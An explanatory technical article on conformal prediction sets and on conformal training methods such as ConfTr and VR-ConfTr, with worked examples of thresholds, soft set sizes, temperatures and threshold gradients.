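# Training classifiers for small prediction sets with differentiable relaxations

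## What are prediction sets, and why train a model to make them small?

A classifier assigns inputs to labels from a fixed list, such as photographs to species or skin lesions to diagnoses. Most classifiers today are neural networks whose last layer gives each label a number between 0 and 1, with the numbers adding up to 1. People read these numbers as probabilities and usually act on the label with the highest one. But the numbers aren't guaranteed to match how often the labels are correct. A network can give its top label 0.95 in many cases and be wrong in a fifth of them.

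A prediction set is the set of labels that a model returns for one input instead of a single label. For example, a model might return one label for a clear photograph and four for a blurred one. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for building these sets so that they contain the true label at a rate the user picks in advance. In *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) trace the method to work by Vovk, Gammerman and others in the late 1990s, and its least computationally demanding form, split conformal prediction, to a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and co-workers. Small sets are more informative than large ones, so researchers have more recently begun to include set size in the training objective for classifiers. Others use the sets to decide when a machine should act and when it should hand the case to a person. These two lines of research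 seem as if they should help each other.

### Split conformal prediction, step by step

The procedure requires a trained classifier and some labelled examples that were not used to train it, called calibration examples. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, score labels by how badly they fit an input. The steps below follow their method but reverse the score, so that a higher score means a better fit.

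1. Choose the miscoverage rate α, the share of inputs whose set may miss the true label. The coverage target is then 1−α.
2. For each of the n calibration examples, compute the conformity score of the true label. The simplest conformity score is the probability that the classifier gives that label.
3. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position α(n+1), rounded down. This score is the threshold τ.
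4. For a new input, score every label and put in the set each label whose score is at least τ.

Suppose α = 0.1 and the true labels of 19 calibration examples got these probabilities: 0.08, 0.22, 0.31, 0.38, 0.45, 0.52, 0.58, 0.63, 0.69, 0.74, 0.78, 0.82, 0.86, 0.89, 0.92, 0.94, 0.96, 0.98, 0.99. Since 0.1 × (19 + 1) = 2, the threshold is the second-lowest of these, 0.22. The model then classifies three new inputs, with five possible labels. The first gets probabilities of 0.91, 0.05, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01, so its set is a singleton, a set with exactly one label. The second gets 0.55, 0.30, 0.10, 0.03 and 0.02, so its set has two labels. The third gets 0.21, 0.21, 0.20, 0.19 and 0.19, and its set is empty because no label reaches 0.22.

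This works largely regardless of the classifier. The new input's true label also has a score, which makes 20 scores in all. If the new example comes from the same source as the other 19, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20, ignoring ties. The set misses the true label only if that score is below 0.22, which makes it one of the two lowest. The chance of a miss is therefore 2/20, and coverage is 18/20, exactly the target.

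The "+1" in the third step matters because it counts the new example along with the calibration examples. With 18 calibration examples, a cut at the second-lowest score would leave out only 1 true label in 18, which is under 10%. But a new example's true label would score below that cut 2 times in 19, or 10.5% of the time. The rule rounds 0.1 × 19 = 1.9 down to 1, so it picks the lowest score. With fewer than nine calibration examples, the position rounds down to zero, and every set has to contain every label.

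### What the guarantee covers

This guarantees marginal coverage, which means that the sets contain the true label at a rate of at least 1−α, averaged over all inputs and all possible calibration samples. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without ties the rate also exceeds the target by at most 1/(n+1). The guarantee holds for any classifier, however poor, and any data distribution, as long as the calibration examples and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one population meet this condition, but it may fail when a classifier is calibrated in one hospital and used in another with different patients and scanners.

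Both averages can hide considerable variation. A deployed system uses one calibration sample, so its coverage depends partly on chance. For independent draws and a continuous score, coverage with 19 calibration examples at α = 0.1 has a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points around a mean of 90%. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 examples, which typically give coverage between 88% and 92%.

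More data does not fix the averaging over inputs. Angelopoulos and Bates give an example in which group A makes up 90% of a population and group B the rest. Sets that always contain the true label for group A and never for group B still reach 90% coverage. Conditional coverage, meaning the same rate for a given input, class or group, would be better, but no useful procedure can guarantee this for single inputs without assumptions about the distribution. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if the inputs vary continuously, any procedure with guaranteed coverage at every input, whatever the distribution, must include any given label, however absurd, with probability at least 1−α. This is because the exact input almost surely never occurred in the calibration data, so the data cannot rule out that an odd label is correct there.

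Coverage is easier to guarantee for classes and known groups. One can calibrate a separate threshold for each class, given about 1/α examples of it. With fewer, the class ends up in every set. *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman, 2016) describes a case with two overlapping classes, one of which supplies 95% of the examples. Without separate thresholds, the common class gets coverage close to 100%, while coverage of the rare class can be quite low.

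### Two scoring rules: THR and APS

The worked example used the rule that Sadinle and colleagues studied, which includes every label whose predicted probability is at least τ. This rule is usually called THR, for threshold, in work on conformal training; other authors call it LAC or HPS. In *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*, Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020) object that THR applies the same cut-off to easy inputs, where one label has nearly all the probability, and to hard inputs, where the probability is spread across many labels. This worsens conditional coverage, even if the classifier has learned the correct probabilities.

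Their alternative, adaptive prediction sets (APS), adds labels from the most probable down until their total probability reaches a threshold. If the probabilities were perfect, the threshold would be 1−α. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and a 90% target, the set would then contain the first two labels. Real probabilities are imperfect, so APS calibrates the threshold instead. A label's conformity score is the combined probability of all the labels ranked below it, which gives 0.4, 0.1 and 0 in this example. The usual version also counts a random fraction of the label's own probability, which lets coverage match the target exactly.

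APS's adaptivity comes with larger sets. *Learning Optimal Conformal Classifiers* (Stutz, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2021) compared the rules on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes. With the same kind of classifier and a 99% target, THR sets held 10.63 labels on average and APS sets held 16.62.

It is less clear whether the extra labels make coverage more even. *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) says that THR's coverage tends to favour easy inputs, while APS's is more evenly spread. But *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* (2020) found that APS favoured harder images. With a 90% target, its sets of 101 to 1,000 labels contained the true label 97% of the time, so coverage on easier images fell below the target. Neither rule achieves conditional coverage with a real network. For this reason, Angelopoulos and Bates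 warn that the procedure with the smallest average set is "not necessarily the best".

### What people do with a set

A prediction set can serve as a shortlist. A dermatologist who sees three candidate diagnoses has less to sift through than one who sees the full catalogue. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) tested this idea in a pre-registered experiment that gave some participants conformal sets, some a fixed number of top labels, and some no help. Conformal sets improved participants' decisions. Both kinds of set had the same coverage, so any difference between them had to come from the way conformal sets vary in size. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way for a person to use such a set is underdefined, because the set leaves out how probable each of its members is.

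The other use is deferral, passing an input to a person or another system instead of acting on the model's answer. The basic rule is to accept the model's answer when the set contains exactly one label and send every other input to a person. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes a looser version, in which the user chooses the largest acceptable set size and defers only above it. Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, apply the basic rule with several experts, and send each input whose set has more than one label to the expert with the best record at distinguishing those labels. The rate α then controls the experts' workload. A higher α shrinks the sets, so the model handles more inputs alone, at some risk to accuracy. With THR, raising α eventually increases deferrals again, because more sets are empty and those inputs also go to an expert. With APS,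 an empty set usually indicates extreme confidence, so Bary and colleagues accept the model's answer.

*From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses both functions at once. Three language models debate a multiple-choice question, and the system builds a THR set from the average of their verbalized probabilities. It acts automatically on a singleton, sends a larger set to a person as a shortlist, and sends an empty set for full review. In 586 cases, the debate ended in agreement on a wrong answer. At α = 0.05, the rule would have prevented automatic action in 81.9% of these cases because the set was not a singleton. Simple cut-offs on the top probability caught errors about as well, but the conformal step added the coverage guarantee and the shortlist.

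That guarantee does not apply to the singletons, as Wang and colleagues stress, and the gap can be large. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) works it out for two labels. A set with both labels is always right and an empty set is always wrong, so the remaining misses all sit among the singletons:

error rate among singletons = (α − share of empty sets) / share of singletons

Suppose α = 0.1, no set is empty and 40% of inputs get a singleton. Then a quarter of the answers that the system acts on are wrong, not the tenth that a reader might expect from "90% coverage".

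### Why train for size, and what recalibration preserves

Classifiers usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true label, averaged over the training examples. Only the true label's probability enters the loss, but set size also depends on the probabilities of the other labels and on the threshold τ. For example, two classifiers might both give the true label 0.5, with one putting the other 0.5 on a single label and the other spreading it over ten labels at 0.05 each. Their loss is identical, but at τ = 0.22 the first returns two labels and the second returns one. Raising the true label's probability from 0.90 to 0.99 lowers the loss, but the set still contains only that label.

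With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, however, minimising cross-entropy recovers the true probabilities, and Sadinle and colleagues proved that thresholding those gives the smallest average set. The case for a different loss is therefore that real models only approximate the true probabilities, and that it may matter where the approximation is poor. Stutz and colleagues take this view. Their method, ConfTr, is a form of conformal training, which trains a model on a loss computed from simulated prediction sets.

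Recalibrating after training preserves marginal coverage, even though a loss that rewards small sets encourages the classifier to drop labels. Stutz and colleagues discard the thresholds used in training and recompute τ on held-out data with the ordinary procedure. The argument about 20 equally likely positions doesn't depend on how the classifier produces its scores, so marginal coverage holds whatever the training loss was. It would hold even if the scores were pure noise, though the sets would then be large random samples of the labels. The guarantee requires calibration data that weren't used to train or choose the model. Someone who compares two models on the calibration examples, keeps the better one and then calibrates on the same examples loses the guarantee.

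With marginal coverage fixed in this way, a training loss can still change how large the sets are and which inputs get sets that miss the true label. A deferral system depends on both, but average size, the usual metric, measures only the first. Average size also doesn't show how many sets contain exactly one label, which matters most for deferral because inputs with larger sets go to a person. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) treats the frequency of these singletons as a separate objective from average size. The average can fall even as singletons become rarer. If half the inputs get one label and half get five, the average is three and half the inputs go to a person. If every input gets two labels, the average drops to two, but every input goes to a person.

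Even when smaller sets do mean more singletons, they may not improve deferral. Suppose that, in the two-label case above, training raises the share of singletons from 40% to 80% at the same α. The person's caseload drops from 60 inputs in 100 to 20, and the error rate among singletons halves to 12.5%. But the system still acts on 10 wrong answers per 100 inputs, and these may now include cases that a person would have caught. The smaller average set may mainly change who makes the mistakes, and on which inputs.

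## How is the construction of a set made differentiable?

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. For each small group of training examples, called a mini-batch, an algorithm computes how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. This only works if the loss responds to small changes, but set size usually doesn't change when the probabilities change slightly. When τ is 0.12 and a label has probability 0.10, lowering that probability to 0.09 doesn't change the set. The derivative of set size is therefore zero almost everywhere. Where a label crosses the threshold, the size jumps by one and has no derivative.

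Stutz and colleagues make set construction differentiable with two approximations. ConfTr gives each label an inclusion value between 0 and 1 instead of either including or excluding it, and it computes τ with a smooth version of sorting. Both approximations are used only during training, so a poor one can leave the sets larger than necessary, but recalibration still guarantees coverage.

### One training step

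ConfTr simulates split conformal prediction on every mini-batch. One update works like this:

1. Split the mini-batch at random into two halves, one for calibration and one for prediction.
2. In the calibration half, compute the conformity score of each example's true label. Take a smooth quantile of these n scores at level α(1 + 1/n). This is τ.
3. In the prediction half, give every label k the inclusion value c_k = σ((s_k − τ)/T). Here s_k is the label's score, T is the temperature, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1.
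4. Add up the inclusion values for each input. The sum is the soft set size.
5. Subtract a target size κ, usually 1, and replace negative results with zero. This gives the size loss, Ω = max(0, soft size − κ).
6. Optionally, compute a classification loss ℒ, which penalises leaving out the true label. Average ℒ + λΩ over the prediction half, where λ is a weight, and take the logarithm.
7. Differentiate the result with respect to the network's parameters, through the inclusion values and through τ, and update the parameters.

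The quantile level in the second step corresponds to the usual position, α(n + 1). With a mini-batch of 500 and α = 0.01, the calibration half has 250 examples and the position is 2.51. The threshold depends mostly on the two or three lowest true-label scores, which makes its gradient noisy.

One way to smooth the quantile is with a sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that each take two numbers and put the smaller one first. In the smooth version, each comparison returns two weighted averages of the two numbers. Given 0.10 and 0.20, it might return 0.127 and 0.173. The averages approach the original numbers as the smoothing gets weaker. The resulting τ blends several scores near the required position, so several examples receive some gradient. Correia, Massoli and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction*, tried two smooth sorting methods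 in their version of ConfTr and chose sorting networks, which were more stable and gave richer gradients.

Soft quantiles are also used outside image classification. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) uses one to train a filter for false claims in the reasoning of language models. Smoothing the quantile is not strictly necessary, though. When there are no ties, a ranked score has a gradient because it changes with the score of whichever example holds that rank, and *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) points out that the threshold's gradient can be computed exactly.

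### What the temperature does

Suppose a classifier gives five labels the probabilities 0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01, and τ is 0.12. The hard set contains the first two labels. The table lists the inclusion values at two temperatures, using the probabilities as scores. Each gradient is the rate at which the soft size rises with that label's score when τ is fixed.

| Probability | In the hard set? | Inclusion value, T = 0.05 | Gradient, T = 0.05 | Inclusion value, T = 0.01 | Gradient, T = 0.01 |
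|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | yes | 1.00 | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.0 |
| 0.25 | yes | 0.93 | 1.3 | 1.00 | 0.0 |
| 0.10 | no | 0.40 | 4.8 | 0.12 | 10.5 |
| 0.04 | no | 0.17 | 2.8 | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| 0.01 | no | 0.10 | 1.8 | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| Total | 2 | 2.60 | 10.7 | 2.12 | 10.5 |

The lower temperature gives a better estimate of the hard size, 2.12 against 2.60. As T approaches zero, the inclusion values approach 0 or 1 and the soft size approaches the hard size, except for a label exactly on the threshold.

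The higher temperature gives more useful gradients. To shrink this hard set to a singleton while keeping the top label, training must drop the label at 0.25. At T = 0.05, the gradient pushes that label down somewhat, along with the three labels below it. At T = 0.01, it barely affects that label, and nearly all of the gradient goes to the label at 0.10. That label is already outside the set, so pushing it down further does not change the hard set for this input.

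The sigmoid's gradient for one label is c_k(1 − c_k)/T, which peaks at 1/(4T) when the score equals τ and falls below 5% of the peak once the score is more than about 4.4T from τ. That distance is 0.22 at T = 0.05 and 0.044 at T = 0.01. A lower temperature therefore gives a larger gradient to fewer labels, and as T approaches zero, no label receives a gradient.

A high temperature inflates the soft size, especially when there are many classes. If 95 of 100 labels are outside the hard set and each still has an inclusion value of 0.05, together they add 4.75 to the soft size. Jia, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Training with Provably Controllable Learning Bounds*, trained two kinds of network with ConfTr on CIFAR-100 and found that the soft size stayed far above the hard size throughout training. They add that no T bounds the approximation error uniformly, because a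 label very close to the threshold always has an inclusion value near 0.5, when the correct value is 0 or 1.

The gap alone doesn't establish Jia and colleagues' conclusion that the training signal is unreliable. Gradient descent depends on the slope of the loss, not its level, and in the example above the worse estimate of size has the more useful slope. Stutz and colleagues found that the choice of T mattered fairly little on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. After training, the average hard set had 2.39 labels at T = 0.01, 2.18 at T = 1 and 2.29 at T = 10. But their model was linear and MNIST has only ten classes, which leaves few excluded labels to inflate the soft size.

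### Why log-probabilities train better

Temperatures like 1 or 10 would make little sense for scores between 0 and 1, because the inclusion values would all be close to 0.5. Stutz and colleagues could use them because their scores during training are the logarithms of the probabilities. The logarithm preserves order, so at test time a hard threshold on log-probabilities gives exactly the same sets as a hard threshold on probabilities, and the switch changes only the gradients.

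A classifier computes its probabilities from unbounded numbers called logits, one for each label. When the logit of label k rises, the label's probability p_k rises at the rate p_k(1 − p_k), while log p_k rises at the rate 1 − p_k. For a label with probability 0.01, these rates are 0.0099 and 0.99. Using probabilities as scores therefore makes the gradient through this unlikely label a hundredth of what it would be with log-probabilities.

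Vanishing gradients are most harmful at the threshold τ. With α = 0.01, the roughly 1% of true labels to which the classifier gives the lowest probabilities determine τ. Raising those probabilities would raise τ and shrink the sets for all other inputs, but their gradients nearly vanish. Cross-entropy doesn't have this problem because it is a log-probability.

Stutz and colleagues suspect that this limited gradient flow makes training with THR or APS on probabilities unstable. On MNIST, ten training runs with APS averaged 5.79 labels per set, with a standard deviation of 3.1 between runs. Training on log-probabilities averaged 2.18 labels, with a standard deviation of 0.025. Correia and colleagues saw the same instability, especially with APS, which adds up probabilities and has no obvious counterpart in logarithms. Both teams therefore train with thresholds on log-probabilities, even when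 they plan to build APS sets afterwards.

Using log-probabilities also changes what T measures, because the inclusion value now depends on the ratio of a label's probability to τ instead of their difference. At T = 1 it is p_k/(p_k + τ), if τ still denotes the cut-off on the probability scale. The five labels in the example then have inclusion values of 0.83, 0.68, 0.45, 0.25 and 0.08, which sum to a soft size of 2.29, and all five receive a gradient.

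### The target size and the logarithm

With κ = 1, an input stops contributing to the size loss once its soft size falls to 1, which isn't quite the same as rewarding more singletons. With κ = 0, the loss keeps decreasing as the set shrinks, until the set is empty. *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (Marani, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) describes the target as minimising a classification loss under the constraint that every set stays at or below a chosen size. ConfTr enforces this constraint only loosely, through a penalty with a fixed weight. Stutz and colleagues tune κ and found that 1 usually works better, particularly with the classification loss, although 0 did better in several of the runs without it.

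The target size of 1 applies to the soft size, so an input can add to the loss even when its hard set contains only one class. For example, with class probabilities of 0.90, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 and a threshold of τ = 0.12, the hard set contains only the first class. At a temperature of T = 0.05 on the probability scale, the soft size is 1.53, so the input adds 0.53 to the loss. At T = 0.01, it adds less than 0.001.

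The logarithm is applied to the average loss over the prediction half. It makes relative changes matter, so cutting the average loss from 10 to 9 counts as much as cutting it from 2 to 1.8. It also makes λ irrelevant when there is no classification loss, because log(λΩ) = log λ + log Ω and log λ is constant. Stutz and colleagues varied λ from 0.005 to 10 in that setting on MNIST, and the average set size stayed between 2.16 and 2.19 labels.

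Correia and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for the logarithm. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) measures how uncertain the label remains for someone who knows the input and the true probabilities. They prove that, for α below 0.5,

H(Y|X) ≤ a constant + (1 − α + 1/(n + 1)) × log(average set size)

where the constant depends only on α, the number of labels and the number n of calibration examples. Minimising the log of the average size therefore lowers an upper bound on the entropy. The entropy itself belongs to the data and stays put, so the hope is that tightening the bound brings the classifier closer to the true probabilities, which give the smallest sets. But cross-entropy is also an upper bound on the same quantity, and Correia and colleagues derive others that are tighter than ConfTr's. Their result makes the size loss a reasonable objective without making it a better one than cross-entropy.

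### The classification loss

The optional loss ℒ has a matrix L of weights, with one row for each possible true label y:

ℒ = L(y,y) × (1 − c_y) + the sum of L(y,k) × c_k over all other labels k

The default is the identity matrix, which makes ℒ equal to 1 − c_y, the degree to which the soft set leaves out the true label. If the true label in the five-label example is the one at 0.10, ℒ is 0.60 at T = 0.05.

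The true label's inclusion value appears in ℒ with a minus sign and in the size loss with weight λ, so its net weight is λ − 1 as long as the soft size exceeds κ. The combined loss therefore pushes the true label's score up if λ is below 1. If λ is above 1, it pushes that score down, but less strongly than it pushes down the wrong labels' scores. Stutz and colleagues chose λ = 0.01 for CIFAR-100 and λ = 5 for EMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters, so on EMNIST any upward pressure on the true labels had to come through τ.

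Other entries in the matrix discourage particular mistakes. A positive L(y,k) penalises including label k in the set when the true label is y, which could help keep two diseases that doctors often confuse out of the same set. Stutz and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100 by dividing the classes into human-made and natural things. The penalty reduced the share of sets for human-made things that also contained a natural one from 40.09% to 15.77%, but the average set grew to 16.5 labels. Multiplying the size loss by a weight for each true class also made sets smaller for chosen classes, but slightly larger on average.

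Later papers use the name ConfTr more loosely. *C-Adapter* (2024) and Marani and colleagues both present it as a classification loss plus λ times a size loss, and the latter give cross-entropy as an example of the classification loss. Cross-entropy keeps pushing the true label's probability up even when that probability is far above the threshold, while 1 − c_y is nearly flat there. Results for "ConfTr" from different papers may therefore come from different losses.

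### Why gradients must pass through τ

It would be simpler to compute τ on the calibration half and then treat it as a constant while differentiating. To see what goes wrong, consider how the soft size responds to a small change in the network's parameters:

change in soft size = the sum over labels of c_k(1 − c_k)/T × (change in s_k − change in τ)

If every score in both halves of the mini-batch rises by the same amount, τ rises by that amount too, so every bracket is zero and the soft size stays the same. This is correct, because the hard sets don't change either, since calibration depends only on how scores compare with one another.

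If τ is held fixed, the brackets no longer cancel, and lowering every score by the same amount lowers the loss without improving the classifier. In the five-label example at T = 0.05, subtracting 0.15 from each score while τ stays at 0.12 reduces the soft size from 2.60 to 1.45 and removes the second label from the hard set. Recalibration then lowers τ by the same 0.15, to −0.03, and the second label returns.

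Probabilities can't all fall together in this way, as logits can, because they add up to 1, but a similar shortcut exists. For each input, the network can put almost all the probability on a single label, whether or not it is the right one. All other scores then drop below the fixed threshold, and every set is a singleton. If more than a share α of these top labels are wrong, recalibration lowers τ to the tiny scores that some true labels received, and the sets become large again.

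The gradient through τ also carries information about which labels are correct. The size loss sums inclusion values in the prediction half without using the true labels there, so unless the loss includes ℒ, true labels affect training only through the calibration half. When the score of a true label near τ rises, τ rises too, and wrong labels drop out of the sets in the prediction half. In the example, raising τ by 0.01 lowers the soft size by about 0.1. If τ were treated as a constant, the gradient would lower the score of every label near it, true or false. Because calibration keeps coverage close to the target, Stutz and colleagues can train on the size loss alone.

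Tan, Rangwala and Maddix (2026), in *Threshold-Aware Conformal Routing*, make a similar argument for models that predict a number with an interval around it. Their network predicts a scale for each input, and calibration finds a single multiplier that converts the scales into interval widths. If the network halves every scale, the multiplier doubles and the widths stay the same. A loss on the scales alone would still reward the halving, so they include a smooth version of the multiplier in the loss. The overall level of the scales then has no effect on the widths, so they fix it with a separate penalty on very large and very small scales.

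### Training with a fixed threshold

Bellotti (2021), in *Optimized conformal classification using gradient descent approximation*, developed a similar method at about the same time as ConfTr. It also trains on soft sets and passes the result to an ordinary conformal predictor, but it leaves calibration out of training. The score is the logit, the threshold is fixed at 1, and κ is 0. Something else then has to stop all the scores from falling, and Bellotti uses a penalty on coverage:

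loss = size loss + λ × (average inclusion value of the true labels − (1 − α))²

Correia and colleagues recount the argument that the value of the threshold doesn't matter because the network can shift its logits to suit any value. With a fixed threshold and a loss that contains only set size, the network could therefore reduce the loss by lowering all its logits. Here the coverage penalty discourages this, since lowering all the logits would also lower the inclusion values of the true labels.

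However, the penalty controls soft coverage, which can differ from actual coverage. Suppose α = 0.1 and every true label has an inclusion value of 0.9. The penalty is zero, but every true label is above the threshold, so hard coverage is 100%. Recalibration will then raise the threshold to a level that wasn't used in training. The balance between size and coverage also depends on λ, which has to be tuned, whereas ConfTr's quantile sets the coverage level directly.

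Using logits can also produce larger sets than using probabilities. On MNIST, Stutz and colleagues found that Bellotti's method reduced the average size of sets built from logits from 3.57 labels to 2.73. But thresholding the probabilities of a classifier trained with cross-entropy already gave an average of 2.23, and training with Bellotti's method raised this to 2.70. A fixed threshold is harder to use with probabilities, because they must sum to 1 and so can't shift freely, and because the right threshold changes as the classifier improves.

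To separate the effect of the fixed threshold from that of the logits, Stutz and colleagues also trained with a fixed threshold on log-probabilities, using their own classification loss. The average set had 2.50 labels on MNIST, against 2.11 for ConfTr with the same loss. On Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), the figures were 2.69 and 1.67. On CIFAR-10, where they retrained only the last layer of an existing network, both methods gave 2.84. Calibrating during training therefore helped on two of the three datasets. The comparison doesn't separate the benefit of recomputing τ from that of differentiating through it, because the fixed-threshold version did neither.

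The threshold can also be a learned parameter. *Efficient and Differentiable Conformal Prediction with General Function Classes* (2022) trains it together with the model, under a constraint on coverage. Counting misses gives no useful gradient, so the method replaces the count with a hinge loss, which grows in proportion to how far a true label's score falls short of a margin. Gradient descent adjusts the model and the threshold, while gradient ascent raises the weight on the constraint whenever the model violates it. The threshold can then adjust as the model improves, without the method computing a new quantile from every mini-batch.

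## How reliable is the gradient of the threshold?

An ordinary training loss such as cross-entropy is an average over examples, so the average gradient of a mini-batch is an unbiased estimate of the full gradient, and its variance falls as the mini-batch grows. The threshold τ is the score that a share α of all true labels fall below, so it depends on the whole data distribution. A photograph of a cat has a conformity score for "cat" but no threshold of its own, so one cannot calculate from that photograph alone how τ would move if the network's parameters changed.

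Leaving aside the logarithm, the gradient of ConfTr's loss is

gradient of the loss = average gradient with τ fixed + (average rate at which the loss changes with τ) × (gradient of τ)

The prediction half of a mini-batch gives good estimates of both averages, but the gradient of τ has to come from the calibration half. Adding the same constant to every score in both halves leaves the loss unchanged, so raising τ has the same effect on the loss as lowering all the prediction half's scores by the same amount. The calibration scores therefore have as much total weight in the gradient as all the prediction scores together.

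### Which examples move the threshold

Noorani, Romero and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Risk Minimization with Variance Reduction*, base their analysis of ConfTr on an identity, and credit an equivalent result to a 2009 paper by Hong:

gradient of τ = average gradient of the true label's score, over examples whose true label scores exactly τ

The identity follows from counting the true labels whose scores cross the threshold τ. A share α of true labels score below τ. A small parameter update raises some scores and lowers others, and τ must move to keep that share at α. True labels that score far from τ stay on the same side of it, so only those that score very close to τ affect the count.

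Suppose that an update raises the scores of half the examples at the threshold by 0.02 and lowers those of the other half by 0.01. If τ stayed put, rising labels would cross upwards from a band 0.02 wide, and falling labels would cross downwards from a band only 0.01 wide. Fewer labels would then be below τ than before. Raising τ by 0.005, the average of +0.02 and −0.01, restores the balance. In general,

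change in the share below τ = density of scores at τ × (change in τ − average change in the scores there)

Setting this to zero gives the identity, and the density, which would be hard to estimate, drops out. The argument relies on scores varying continuously from example to example and changing smoothly with the parameters.

With α = 0.01, the examples at the threshold are unusual, because 99% of true labels score higher. They may be badly drawn digits or mislabeled images, and there is little reason to expect a parameter update to change their scores in similar ways.

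### One example per mini-batch

Without smoothing, the threshold of a mini-batch is the score of a single calibration example, such as the third-lowest of 250. The threshold's gradient is that score's gradient, because a small enough parameter change doesn't reorder the scores. Noorani and colleagues point out that a smooth sorting method in the code of Stutz and colleagues returns exactly the ordinary quantile when the smoothing is weak compared with the gaps between scores. Smoothing can still make a difference over many updates, because two examples eventually swap ranks and the unsmoothed gradient then jumps from one example's gradient to the other's.

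A larger mini-batch brings the sample threshold closer to the true τ, but the threshold's gradient still comes from one example, in effect picked at random from those near τ. In the case above, the estimate is +0.02 half the time and −0.01 the other half. Its standard deviation is 0.015, three times the correct value of 0.005, whether the calibration half has 250 examples or 250,000. Noorani and colleagues prove more generally that as the mini-batch grows, ConfTr's estimate becomes correct on average, but its variance approaches the variance of the score gradients among examples at the threshold, which isn't zero. This variance also affects the gradient of the whole loss, since that one example has half of the total weight.

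The proof assumes that ConfTr's smooth quantile equals the ordinary one. With stronger smoothing, the gradient of τ averages over a few examples, so the result doesn't strictly apply. Training can still work when the noise averages out, because gradient descent takes thousands of steps and a low learning rate lets their errors cancel. The theory therefore predicts that training will be slow and erratic but still move towards the right goal.

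### Averaging over neighbours

The remedy that Noorani and colleagues propose, VR-ConfTr (for variance-reduced conformal training), estimates τ and its gradient separately:

1. Compute τ from the calibration half as an ordinary sample quantile.
2. Find the m calibration examples whose true-label scores are closest to τ.
3. Average the gradients of those m scores. This is the estimate of the gradient of τ.
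4. On the prediction half, compute the average gradient of the loss with τ fixed, and the average rate at which the loss changes with τ.
5. Combine these in the formula at the start of this section and update the network.

The extra cost is small, since the method averages a handful of score gradients where ConfTr would use about one.

The choice of m trades variance against bias. Noorani and colleagues analyse a version that averages over all n calibration examples within a fixed distance ε of τ. If a share p of examples fall in this window, the variance of the estimate is at most about 2/(pn) times the variance of a single gradient from the window. With n = 250 and p = 0.02, the window holds five examples on average and the bound is 0.4 times the single-example variance, plus a tiny term for the 0.6% of mini-batches in which the window is empty. A wider window lowers the variance further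 but includes examples farther from the threshold, which may respond differently to an update. If the window covers every example, the estimate is the average score gradient over all of them, which has no particular connection with τ. Noorani and colleagues also treat the estimated τ as exact.

If ε is fixed, the variance vanishes as the mini-batch grows. The experiments fix m instead, because the best ε changed from one update to the next. With m fixed, a larger mini-batch reduces the bias because the m neighbours are closer to τ, but the variance stays at roughly 1/m of its single-example value. For both to vanish, m would have to grow with the mini-batch, but more slowly. In the running example, m = 6 cuts the standard deviation from 0.015 to about 0.006, which is still more than the 0.005 being estimated.

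Noorani and colleagues tried values of m from 4 to 20 on MNIST with mini-batches of 500. Larger values consistently reduced the variance, but beyond the best value the bias raised the training loss and enlarged the sets. The best m was 4 or 6 on all five of their datasets. A small α limits how large m can usefully be. At α = 0.01, their threshold is the third-lowest of 250 calibration scores, so at most two of its neighbours can lie below it. The six nearest examples must therefore extend to at least the sixth-lowest score, and the twenty nearest to at least the twentieth-lowest, which would be the threshold for α = 0.08. This skews the average towards examples that the network handles better.

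Noorani and colleagues checked the mini-batch estimates of τ and its gradient against values computed on all the MNIST data after each update. VR-ConfTr's estimates had lower variance than ConfTr's, and their bias stayed low with a suitable m. VR-ConfTr also trained faster, reaching a lower loss than ConfTr in a tenth of the epochs (passes through the training data) on MNIST, and smaller sets in a third of the epochs on Fashion-MNIST. The evidence on stability is more mixed. Final set size varied less between runs than with ConfTr on three datasets but more on the other two, so noise in the gradient of τ is evidently not the only thing that makes runs differ.

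### What a small mini-batch does to τ itself

VR-ConfTr improves the gradient of τ but still computes τ from a single mini-batch, and τ can be far off when α is small. Suppose α = 0.01 and the mini-batch has 100 examples, 50 of which are used for calibration. The required position among the sorted scores is 0.01 × 51 = 0.51, but the lowest score is at position 1. The ordinary procedure would therefore put every label in every set. Training instead uses a sample quantile, which can't go below the lowest score, so τ is roughly the lowest of the 50 scores.

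The table shows the consequences for a classifier with continuous scores. The miss rate is the share of all true labels that score below the mini-batch's τ, and should be 1%.

| Mini-batch | Calibration examples | Position α(n + 1) | Score used as τ | Average miss rate | Range for the middle 90% of mini-batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0.51 | lowest | 2.0% | 0.1% to 5.8% |
| 500 | 250 | 2.51 | second-lowest | 0.8% | 0.1% to 1.9% |
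| 1,000 | 500 | 5.01 | fifth-lowest | 1.0% | 0.4% to 1.8% |

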